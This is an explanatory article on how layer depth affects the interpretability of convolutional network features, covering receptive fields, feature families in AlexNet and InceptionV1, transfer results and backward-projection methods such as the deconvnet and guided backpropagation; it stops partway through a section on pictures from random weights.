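# Layer depth and the interpretability of convolutional network features

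## What is a feature map, and how much of the image does each unit see?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a grid of numbers, usually a photograph, into another set of numbers through a sequence of layers. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per category, such as "fire engine" or "red fox". The layers in between produce stacks of smaller grids, called feature maps. Training adjusts millions of weights in these layers until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs. Because nobody writes the layers by hand, engineers end up with a working classifier but no description of how it works. Interpretability research tries to supply that description. Much of it proceeds layer by layer, because the feature maps in early layers still look like the image and those in late layers mostly do not.

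The design draws on biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond only to a small region of the animal's field of view. Kunihiko Fukushima used the same principle in 1980 to build a layered network called the neocognitron, and by the end of the 1980s several groups had trained such networks on handwritten characters. Convolutional networks became the standard tool of computer vision after one of them, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Newer architectures have since replaced them for some purposes.

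### One image through AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented AlexNet as a deep network. It is small by later standards, which makes it a convenient example. The widely copied version takes a photograph of 227 × 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. (The original team gave the size as 224 × 224, but the arithmetic below comes out even only with 227.)

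The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network places a filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant to get a single number. It repeats this calculation every four pixels along the row, then moves down four pixels and starts the next row. This operation is called convolution, and the four-pixel step is its stride. An 11-pixel window fits (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 times across the 227-pixel-wide image, so each filter produces a 55 × 55 grid of numbers, called its feature map.

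The layer's 96 filters produce 96 feature maps, each of which is one channel. A unit is one position in one channel, and its activation is its value for a given image. Every unit in a channel uses the same weights, so if a pattern in the image moves four pixels to the right, the activation it produces moves one unit to the right.

The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), f(x) = max(0, x), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose it because networks that use it train quickly, but some nonlinear function is necessary in any case, since a stack of convolutions without one would be equivalent to a single larger convolution.

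Max-pooling then shrinks each channel from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. A 3 × 3 window moves across the grid with a stride of two and keeps only the largest activation at each position, so the output doesn't record where in the window that activation was. AlexNet also rescales activations by those in neighbouring channels, a normalisation step that many later designs dropped.

The second convolutional layer, conv2, applies filters to these maps, as conv1 did to the photograph. Its 256 filters are 5 × 5 and span many channels, so a unit can respond to a combination of first-layer features. Padding, a border of zeros around the input, keeps the grid at 27 × 27. The layer therefore has 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 units, the number Krizhevsky and colleagues give. After another pooling step, conv3, conv4 and conv5 use 3 × 3 filters and have 384, 384 and 256 channels on a 13 × 13 grid. A final pooling step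 reduces the output to 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers.

The remaining layers are fully connected. Each of the 4,096 units in fc6 has its own weight for each of the 9,216 numbers, so this layer alone has nearly 38 million of the network's roughly 60 million weights. Units in fc6 are no longer arranged in a spatial grid, so they have no position in the image. The next layer, fc7, also has 4,096 units, and fc8 then produces one score for each of the 1,000 categories.

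### The receptive field

A unit in conv1 depends on an 11 × 11 patch of the photograph and on nothing outside it. A unit in conv2 depends on a 5 × 5 patch of pooled units, each of which depends on a patch of its own, so the region of the photograph that can affect it is larger. That region is the unit's receptive field. Two quantities are enough to follow its width through the network: the width r itself, and the spacing j between neighbouring units, measured in pixels of the input image. For a layer l with filter width k and stride s,

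r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1)

j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

starting from r = 1 and j = 1 at the image. The reasoning is short. A window over k neighbouring units spans k − 1 gaps, each gap is j pixels wide in the photograph, and so the window adds (k − 1)j pixels to the field that a single unit already had. The stride then spreads the new layer's units further apart. The ReLU acts on one position at a time, and so does the normalisation, so neither changes r or j.

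For AlexNet, conv1 gives r = 11 and j = 4. The first pooling step adds two gaps of four pixels, increasing r to 19, and doubles j to 8. Conv2 then adds four gaps of eight pixels, increasing r to 51. The same calculation applies to the later layers.

| Layer | Filter or window width k | Stride s | Receptive field r (pixels) | Spacing j (pixels) | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 55 × 55 | 96 |
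| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 96 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 256 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 256 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 384 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 384 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 256 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 195 | 32 | 6 × 6 | 256 |
| fc6 | 6 | 1 | 355 | 32 | 1 × 1 | 4,096 |

The fc6 row treats the fully connected layer as a convolution whose filter covers the whole 6 × 6 grid. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) point out this equivalence in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They list the same receptive fields and explain that the 355-pixel field is wider than the 227-pixel image because it extends into the padding. In earlier layers, units near the edge of the grid also have fields that lie partly outside the image, even though those fields are smaller.

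Most of the growth comes from stride. A 3 × 3 filter applied to the photograph would add two pixels to the field's width, while the 3 × 3 filters of conv3 add 32, because neighbouring units in their input are 16 pixels apart in the photograph. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) solve the recursion in closed form in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The field's width is one plus the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides, where k is the layer's filter width. Padding shifts the field's position but doesn't change its width.

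### Other networks, other depths

Four families of network appear often in research on depth. AlexNet is the oldest. VGG, from Oxford, replaced AlexNet's large filters with many successive layers of 3 × 3 filters; VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, applies filters of several sizes in parallel to each layer's output and stacks the results. ResNet, short for residual network, uses skip connections, which add the input of a small block of layers to the block's output. This makes it practical to train networks with a hundred or more layers.

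The receptive field grows far more slowly per layer in VGG-16 than in AlexNet. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) tabulates both. The third convolution has a receptive field of 99 pixels in AlexNet and 10 in VGG-16, and the fifth has 163 and 24. It takes eleven convolutions to reach 132 pixels in VGG-16, a size AlexNet nearly reaches with four. VGG-16 begins with a stride of one, so its early filters add only two pixels each, and only its pooling steps increase the spacing between units. By the last pooling step, the receptive fields are similar in size, at 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16.

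A layer number on its own is therefore not very informative, partly because people count layers differently. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* counts eight layers in AlexNet, the ones that have weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in their 2014 paper, count twenty because they number each ReLU, pooling and normalisation step separately, so their "layer 5" is conv2. Layer names are not consistent across networks either. VGG-M, a close relative of AlexNet with smaller filters and strides at the start, also has a conv2, but its receptive field is 27 pixels wide, compared with 51 in AlexNet. In VGG-16, "conv5" refers to a block of three convolutions, the eleventh to the thirteenth. Two studies that report opposite findings for "layer 4" of different networks may not disagree.

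Receptive field size works fairly well as a common scale for comparing layers in AlexNet and VGG, but less well in networks with several routes from image to output. Each route in such a network has its own receptive field, and Araujo and colleagues show that a unit's field is the largest of these, provided the routes line up. If they don't, even neighbouring units in the same layer can have fields of different sizes. The field also soon becomes larger than the image. Araujo and colleagues give a size of 483 pixels for the last feature map of ResNet-50 and 1,507 for that of the 152-layer version, while the photographs are only a little over 200 pixels across. Once the field covers the whole image, its size no longer distinguishes one deep layer from another.

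### The gradient with respect to the image

The recursion gives the pixels that can affect a unit, but not how much each one does. That is usually measured with the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image.

For a given unit and photograph, the gradient contains one number for each colour value of each pixel. That number is how much the unit's activation rises or falls per unit of change in the colour value, when that value is raised by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. The gradient has the same shape as the photograph, so one can display it as a picture.

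Backpropagation, the method also used in training, computes a unit's sensitivity to all 154,587 values of an AlexNet input in one backward pass, without changing pixels one at a time. The pass starts with a 1 at the chosen unit and a 0 at every other unit of that layer, then works back to the image using the chain rule. At a convolution, it spreads each value over the positions that fed it, in proportion to the filter's weights. At a ReLU, it passes a value on only where the forward activation was positive, and at a max-pooling step it sends the whole value to the position that held the maximum. Training runs the same pass from the classification error and uses the result to change the weights, which stay fixed here.

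The gradient describes how a unit responds to small changes in one photograph. If a ReLU has set the unit to zero, its gradient is zero at every pixel, even though a larger change to the image might well activate it.

### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this gradient to measure how influence spreads inside the receptive field. They define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels whose influence on the unit is not negligible, and they found it to be much smaller than the theoretical field that the recursion gives. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective receptive field" for the entire region that could possibly influence a unit, which is the theoretical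 field here.)

Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field tend to affect it more than those at the edge because more paths connect them to the unit. In a one-dimensional network with filters three wide, stride one, every weight equal to one and no ReLU, the gradient at a pixel is the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. After two layers, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. After three layers, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. After ten layers, the field is 21 pixels wide, and the pixel at either end has one path while the central pixel has 8,953. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the gradient at the centre is about 80 million times the gradient at a corner.

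As layers accumulate, these counts approach a Gaussian bell curve. Luo and colleagues take its standard deviation as the rough radius of the effective field, and for n layers of width k with equal weights it is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With ten layers of width three, the theoretical receptive field is 21 pixels wide, and the standard deviation of the effective field is about 2.6 pixels. With forty layers, the theoretical field is nearly four times as wide, at 81 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, to about 5.2. In general, the theoretical field grows linearly with the number of layers and the effective field grows with the square root of that number, so the effective field covers a smaller share of the theoretical field as the network deepens.

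Real filters do not have equal weights. For random weights with an average of zero, the average gradient is zero at every pixel, so Luo and colleagues track the gradient's variance, which spreads in the same way as the gradient does with equal weights. For ReLUs they also assume that the pattern of active units is independent of the weights, which simplifies the analysis but is not true. Their simulations still agree reasonably well with the theory. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the effective field rose with depth at a slope of 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical field fell at a slope of 0.43, also compared with a predicted 0.5.

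Training can enlarge the effective field. The same team trained a ResNet to segment street scenes. The units in its top convolutional layer had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it, which is about 7 per cent of the theoretical area. A second ResNet, trained to classify 32 × 32 images, had a theoretical field of 74 × 74. Its effective field grew a good deal during training but still did not fill the image.

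Both trained examples are ResNets, whose skip connections make the effective field smaller because a signal that bypasses a block does not spread sideways in it. Strides and pooling make the field larger. The 7 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate the effective field in AlexNet or VGG. Mahendran and Vedaldi provided looser evidence for AlexNet in 2014, when they reconstructed a photograph from only the central 5 × 5 units of each layer. In some layers, the recovered region was clearly smaller than the theoretical field of those units. They did not measure the difference, but their method also suggests that the effective field is smaller than the theoretical one, without relying on path counts or random weights.

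## What do early and deep layers respond to?

A unit can only respond to patterns that fit within its receptive field, which is 11 pixels across in AlexNet's conv1 and 163 in conv5. The weights learned in training determine which of those patterns it responds to. In the first layer, researchers can read the pattern directly from the weights. For later layers, they usually collect the images that activate a channel most strongly and look for what those images share.

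### The first layer

A conv1 filter has one weight for each colour value in an 11 × 11 patch, so one can display its weights as a small colour picture. This stops working at conv2, where each filter takes dozens of channels as input instead of three colours. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, noted that most feature visualisation was limited to the first layer for this reason.

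Most of the pictures show either stripes or a blob of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out towards the edge of a patch:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ)/λ + φ)

The angle θ sets the direction of the stripes, λ their spacing, σ the size of the patch and φ the position of the stripes within it. Such a filter activates strongly where the photograph has an edge or bar at the matching angle, and weakly or not at all on a plain surface. The blobs respond to contrast between near-complementary colours, such as blue and yellow.

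Networks learn these filters very reliably, from different collections of photographs and even without labels. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) write in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that anything else in the first layer makes people suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. The Gabor formula seems to capture most of what matters about the filters. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019), researchers restricted some layers to filters of this form, and the networks were about as accurate as standard ones.

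Looking at early filters can also expose design faults. Zeiler and Fergus saw that AlexNet's first layer had many very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that its stride of four caused artefacts in the second layer. They reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to two. A single network then misclassified 38.4 per cent of validation photographs, down from 40.5 per cent.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

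In 2020, researchers at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 channels, which they call neurons, in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families with similar responses. According to Dynamically Typed's newsletter summary, *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, 85 per cent of the first layer's filters detect either lines or colour contrasts. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families. The table gives examples, with receptive fields calculated using the recursion in the previous section and the widest route through each layer's parallel filters.

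| Layer | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) | Examples of what the channels detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Edges (Gabor filters), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges regardless of which side is darker (complex Gabor detectors) |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines (about a quarter of the channels), small curves, corners, textures, one tiny circle |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, absence of colour |
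| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, very small heads |

The weights between neighbouring layers explain how some of these families arise. Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, one for edges that go from dark to light and one for the reverse. The ReLU removes negative values, so each filter responds to only one of these cases. A complex Gabor detector in conv2d1 has positive weights on both filters of a pair and on other Gabor filters at similar angles. It therefore responds whichever side of the edge is darker, and its response depends less on the edge's exact position.

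The next two layers assemble shapes. Channels in conv2d2 combine short edge segments at gradually changing angles into small curves, and channels in mixed3a combine curves into circles and eyes. A black-and-white detector in mixed3a is simpler, because nearly all its large weights are negative connections from colour detectors, so any colour in its receptive field suppresses it.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious family, fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, such as where a hummingbird's feathers meet a blurred background. They feed mainly into the boundary detectors of mixed3b, which combine them with edges and colour contrast. The same team found this family in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers, so for this feature at least, relative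 depth is a better guide to where it appears than layer number.

People sorted the channels into these families, studying some for months and others for a few minutes. Many channels in mixed3b fit no simple description. The evidence is strongest for the curve detectors, which Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested in *Curve Detectors* on drawn curves as well as photographs. Mixed3b has ten of them, each responding to curves in a different range of orientations. Some drawn curves activated a detector by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically.

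The ten detectors also left gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger set, and found more curve detectors. These do not correspond to any single channel, so a catalogue of channels misses some features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still leaves understanding the network on a larger scale to future work.

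### From corners to whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus had surveyed all the convolutional layers of their modified AlexNet seven years earlier, in less detail. They found the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation photographs for each of a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5. They then used a backward projection method called a deconvnet to picture the structure that had caused each activation, and displayed this picture beside the corresponding image patch.

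Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, including mesh patterns and printed text. Layer 4 was more category-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs. Dogs account for 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a dog-face channel is unusually useful to a network trained on it. Layer 5 responded to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

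The patches alone can mislead. One set of nine in layer 5 seemed to have nothing in common, but the projected pictures showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. The nine patches also show only a channel's strongest responses. Cammarata and colleagues found that strong activations of a curve detector were many orders of magnitude rarer than weak ones, and that weak ones came from a much more mixed set of images. Descriptions such as "dog faces" are therefore most reliable for a channel's strongest responses.

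Early features also develop sooner in training than deep ones. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the early layers settled within a few passes through the training photographs, while the deep layers developed only after 40 to 50 passes.

### Why deep feature maps stop looking like the photograph

Suppose AlexNet receives a photograph of a dog. A conv1 channel for vertical edges produces a 55 × 55 map that shows the vertical parts of the dog's outline in the right places. The map looks like a sketch of the photograph with some lines missing.

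A conv5 channel has a 13 × 13 grid, or 169 positions, compared with 3,025 in conv1. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so a face 80 pixels wide spans only about five of them, too few to show the eyes or ears. The two max-pooling steps before conv5 also lose exact positions.

Resolution is only part of the explanation. Even on a full-size grid, a map of complex Gabor activations would not show which side of an edge was darker, and a map of curve activations would contain almost nothing about colour or shading. These features are useful for classification because they respond the same way to many versions of a pattern. They therefore lose the differences between those versions, which include much of what makes one photograph look different from another.

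Deep maps can also be mostly zero. Almost every photograph has edges in many places, but most have no dog's face, and those that do usually have one in only a single region. A channel that responds to dog faces will therefore be zero over most of its grid, so its map looks like a few bright squares on a dark background. Cammarata and colleagues found that the curve detectors in mixed3b, a fairly early layer, were active at only about 10 per cent of positions. Channels for rarer patterns are presumably active less often, although a channel that also responds weakly to many other things may not be.

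### Invariance and categories, measured by layer

Zeiler and Fergus tested invariance by shifting five photographs vertically, scaling them and rotating them, each by varying amounts. For each altered version, they measured the Euclidean distance between its activations and the original's in layer 1 and in layer 7, the last layer before the category scores. Small changes had a large effect on layer 1 and a smaller effect on layer 7, where the effect of shifting and scaling grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

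The final classification was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation, except for an object with rotational symmetry. This is plausible because the training photographs show dogs at many positions and sizes but seldom upside down. Five photographs and two layers are enough to show the contrast between the two ends of the network, but not to locate where in between the invariance develops.

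Zeiler and Fergus also tested how layers respond to parts of objects. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part of each face, and recorded which activations rose and which fell. If a layer represents "left eye" consistently, covering the left eye should change the activations in the same direction for every dog. In layer 5, the mismatch between dogs was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. In layer 7, the scores were much closer, at 0.068 to 0.069 for the parts and 0.073 for random regions. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may do more to distinguish breeds, though a sample of five dogs is too small to establish this.

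Linear classifiers give the clearest measurements by layer. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations for each category and chooses the category with the highest sum, so it succeeds only if the layer already separates the categories in a simple way. Zeiler and Fergus tested their ImageNet-trained network this way on two photograph collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. They first removed the few photographs that also appeared in these collections from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network. They then kept its weights fixed and trained linear classifiers on the Caltech photographs.

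| Layer supplying the activations | Caltech-101 accuracy (%) | Caltech-256 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

Layer 7 cannot contain more information about a photograph than layer 1, because the network computes layer 7 from layer 1. The rise in accuracy therefore means the information about categories has become easier to use. It has also become more compact, since the pooled output of layer 1 has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers and layer 7 has 4,096. On Caltech-256, the largest gain after layer 2 comes between layers 4 and 5, around where the pictures begin to show whole objects. On Caltech-101, accuracy stops improving at layer 5.

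### General and task-specific features

The Caltech categories resemble those in ImageNet, so layer 7's success on them does not show how much its features depend on the original task. To measure this, Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those on B. If the resulting network classifies B as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features are general, at least for that pair of tasks.

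Cutting a network in two might by itself reduce its accuracy. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied and froze the first n layers of network B and retrained the remaining layers on the same categories. They repeated the comparison for every n from 1 to 7, using four random divisions of the categories.

A network trained normally on 500 categories classified 62.5 per cent of validation photographs correctly. Copying one or two layers from A barely reduced accuracy. Copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. But the control also lost accuracy when the network was split in the middle, particularly after layers 4 and 5. Adjacent layers there had adapted to each other during training, and retraining the upper layers didn't restore that fit. This accounts for most of the drop at layers 3 to 5. At layers 6 and 7 the control's accuracy was nearly back to normal,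 so most of the drop there came from features that were specific to A.

The result also depends on how similar the tasks are. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one set and natural things in the other, copying seven layers cost 25 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 8 for the random division. Even so, distant features were much better than random filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance once they filled three layers. (That collapse may partly reflect the training settings.)

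Specific features can still be a good starting point. When all the layers kept learning after the transfer, the networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than those trained only on B. The control networks, which trained for just as long, didn't show the same improvement.

Recent work complicates the idea that deep filters become specific. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, splits the work of an AlexNet filter between two sets of filters. One set combines neighbouring positions within a single channel, and the other combines channels at a single position. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) builds on a finding that eight spatial patterns can replace the position-combining filters in every layer without a major loss of accuracy. Idealised filters based on Gaussian curves and their derivatives worked almost as well as the learned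 ones.

The spatial patterns in older networks seem somewhat more varied. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018) split the filters of VGG-16 into 3 × 3 grids of weights and mapped which grids were common in layers 2 to 13. In the first two of these layers, the common grids were edges at every angle. Line-like patterns also appeared in layer 4, followed by bullseyes and crossing lines in deeper layers.

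This is consistent with the results of Yosinski and colleagues, who transferred the spatial patterns and the combinations of channels together. A 3 × 3 bullseye is not specific to dogs or keyboards. If eight patterns are enough at every depth in ConvNeXt, then its deep features are specific mainly because of which channels the network combines, which can't be seen in the spatial filters.

### A network designed to change gradually

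An ordinary convolutional layer can rearrange its channels, so channel 12 may respond to fur in one layer and to something unrelated in the next. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) designed a network called FA-CNN to prevent this. It provides a partial test of whether depth itself makes feature maps unreadable.

The skip connections of a ResNet, which add a block's input X to its output F(X), keep channels partly in order. But F(X) can be large enough to overwhelm X. FA-CNN limits it:

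X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) · X_(L−1) + (1/L) · tanh(F(X_(L−1))))

L is the layer's number, and tanh keeps the new contribution between −1 and 1. Layer 2 weights the old maps and the new contribution equally, while layer 24 gives the new contribution a weight of only 1/24. Apart from the ReLU and pooling, the maps are a running average of the layers' contributions so far. Farvardin and Chapman prove that if one multiplies each layer's maps by L/24 and pools them to the same size, no value changes by more than 1/24 from one layer to the next.

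The last step assigns channels to categories. With 600 channels and 100 categories, channels 1 to 6 belong to the first category, 7 to 12 to the second, and so on. A category's score is the average of its six maps over all positions, with no further weights. Averaging the six maps at each position gives the same heatmap that Grad-CAM, a widely used explanation method, would produce for that layer.

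In a photograph of a stork, the early maps for the stork category are active over the grass as well as the bird. The activity over the grass fades after layer 9, and from layer 12 the maps concentrate on the bird, eventually on its head and upper leg. In a photograph of a shipping crate near a rubbish bin, the early maps are noisy and separate the two objects poorly. The design makes it possible to follow a category's map through the network, but the early maps aren't reliable evidence for that category.

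At L = 1 the formula gives the input a weight of zero, so the first layer completely replaces the photograph's pixels. The guarantee of small steps is also weaker in the early layers than it sounds, because multiplying by L/24 shrinks their values. Without that rescaling, a unit can fall from 1 to 0 between layers 1 and 2, whereas at layer 24 it can change by at most 1/12. FA-CNN does demonstrate that a deep network can classify well without rearranging its channels at every layer. Its deep maps don't look like the image, but they are readable because they mark where the evidence for a category lies.

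FA-CNN loses little accuracy on the datasets that Farvardin and Chapman tried. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories. In the table, the twin has the same layers as FA-CNN but ordinary skip connections and an ordinary final layer. The last two columns show ResNets trained with a standard procedure, while all the other networks were trained with a simplified one.

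| Accuracy (%) on | FA-CNN | Twin | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, standard training | ResNet-50, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.13 | 92.97 | 93.57 | 91.50 | 94.89 | 94.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.03 | 75.07 | 73.96 | 72.45 | 77.31 | 78.10 |
| ImageNet-100 | 81.78 | 76.98 | 77.74 | 76.76 | 83.44 | 82.96 |

FA-CNN beats its ordinary counterpart on all three datasets and trails the best ResNet by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the training procedure, but there is no result for FA-CNN trained with the standard procedure to test this. More categories could require more computation. At six channels per category, the full ImageNet would require 6,000 channels in every layer, and Farvardin and Chapman did not test a network of that size.

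## How is one activation traced back to pixels?

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to help identify the textures, dog faces and keyboards of the deeper layers. A deconvnet is a form of backward projection. It turns a single activation into a picture by sending a signal from the chosen unit back through the layers to the pixels. The pictures are often sharp and easy to recognise, but since 2018 researchers have disagreed about how much of that sharpness comes from the unit and how much from the photograph that activated it.

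### The deconvnet, step by step

The network first processes a photograph in the usual way. At every max-pooling step, the deconvnet records which position in each window held the largest activation. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. One then picks an activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and sends the result backwards. On the way down, the deconvnet repeats three operations, skipping the first where a layer has no pooling:

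1. Unpooling puts each value back in the position that its switch recorded and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed ones to follow the same rule.
3. Filtering replaces each value with a copy of the filter that produced it, multiplied by that value and placed over the positions the filter had covered. Overlapping copies add up. In mathematical terms, this is a convolution with the transposed filter, which is the original flipped vertically and horizontally.

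Suppose a network takes the one-dimensional image (0, 0, 3, 3, 3) and has a single filter, (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The feature map is (0, 3, 0, 0), and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Max-pooling over pairs gives (3, 0), and the switch for the first pair records that the maximum was in the second position. To project the 3 back to pixels, the deconvnet restores it to that position and replaces it with 3 × (−1, 1). The result is (0, −3, 3, 0, 0), which steps from dark to light between the second and third pixels, as the image does.

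If the step moves one pixel to the left, the image becomes (0, 3, 3, 3, 3). The pooled output is again (3, 0), but the switch now points to the first position, so the projection is (−3, 3, 0, 0, 0). The difference between the two projections comes entirely from the switches.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale in AlexNet. The receptive field of a conv5 unit covers 7 × 7 × 256 positions after the second pooling step and 19 × 19 × 96 after the first. The unit's projection can therefore draw on up to 47,200 switches, each of which records one of nine positions, while the activation is a single number. If the projection from a dog-face unit shows a tilted head with both ears in the right places, that arrangement came from the photograph through the switches, because a single number can't have supplied it. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that a projection resembles a small piece of the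 original image because the switches are peculiar to that image.

They also checked whether the projections point to the right part of the photograph. They slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the total activity in the strongest channel of layer 5. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. This is evidence that the projection shows the right location, but it does not test the projection's detail. The experiment also showed that the strongest channel is not always the one that matters most for the classification. In a photograph of a car, the channel responded mainly to text, while the category score was most sensitive to the wheel.

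### Three ways back through a ReLU

Ordinary backpropagation handles pooling and convolution the same way a deconvnet does. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the methods in a common form and show that they differ only in how they treat the ReLU.

Let y be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that arrives on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes R on if y is positive. The deconvnet passes R on if R is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, passes R on if both are positive. The table applies the three rules to the same three units.

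| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value y | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal R | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit 1 was active, and its signal of −1 means that slightly more activity there would lower the chosen activation. Only the plain gradient keeps this information. Unit 2 was below zero, so the ReLU set it to zero and it contributed nothing to the chosen activation, yet the deconvnet gives it the strongest signal of the three.

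The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that negative signals are blocked because they belong to features that reduce the activation under study. Blocking them makes the picture cleaner but omits whatever inhibits the unit. This is a problem for the black-and-white detector in InceptionV1, which works mainly through inhibition by colour detectors. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet discard the signals that would reach those detectors directly.

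The choice of rule makes no difference in conv1, where the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all give a picture of the filter itself. From conv5, the signal passes back through the ReLUs of four earlier layers, and the differences accumulate. Nie and colleagues compared the three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat, starting from the category scores of a trained VGG-16. The plain gradient was very noisy. The deconvnet's picture was recognisable but had an odd texture, and guided backpropagation gave a cleaner picture with some of the background removed.

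The deconvnet has a further weakness in networks without max-pooling, such as those of Springenberg and colleagues, which shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions instead. These networks have no switches to record, and the deconvnet's ReLU rule ignores the forward values, so the backward pass doesn't depend on the photograph. A given unit therefore has the same picture for every image, apart from its overall strength. That may be acceptable for an early unit that responds to one kind of edge, but a deep unit can respond to dogs in many poses, and no fixed picture matches them all. Guided backpropagation still uses the pattern of active ReLUs, which varies from one photograph to the next. This fits the assessment in *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) that guided backpropagation performs better than the deconvnet, especially in higher layers.

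### Pictures from random weights

A sharp picture helps interpretation only if it depends on where the signal started. Nie and colleagues found reason to doubt that it does in their tabby experiment. When they started from randomly chosen categories instead of the highest-scoring one, the plain gradient changed greatly, but the other two methods produced almost the same picture.

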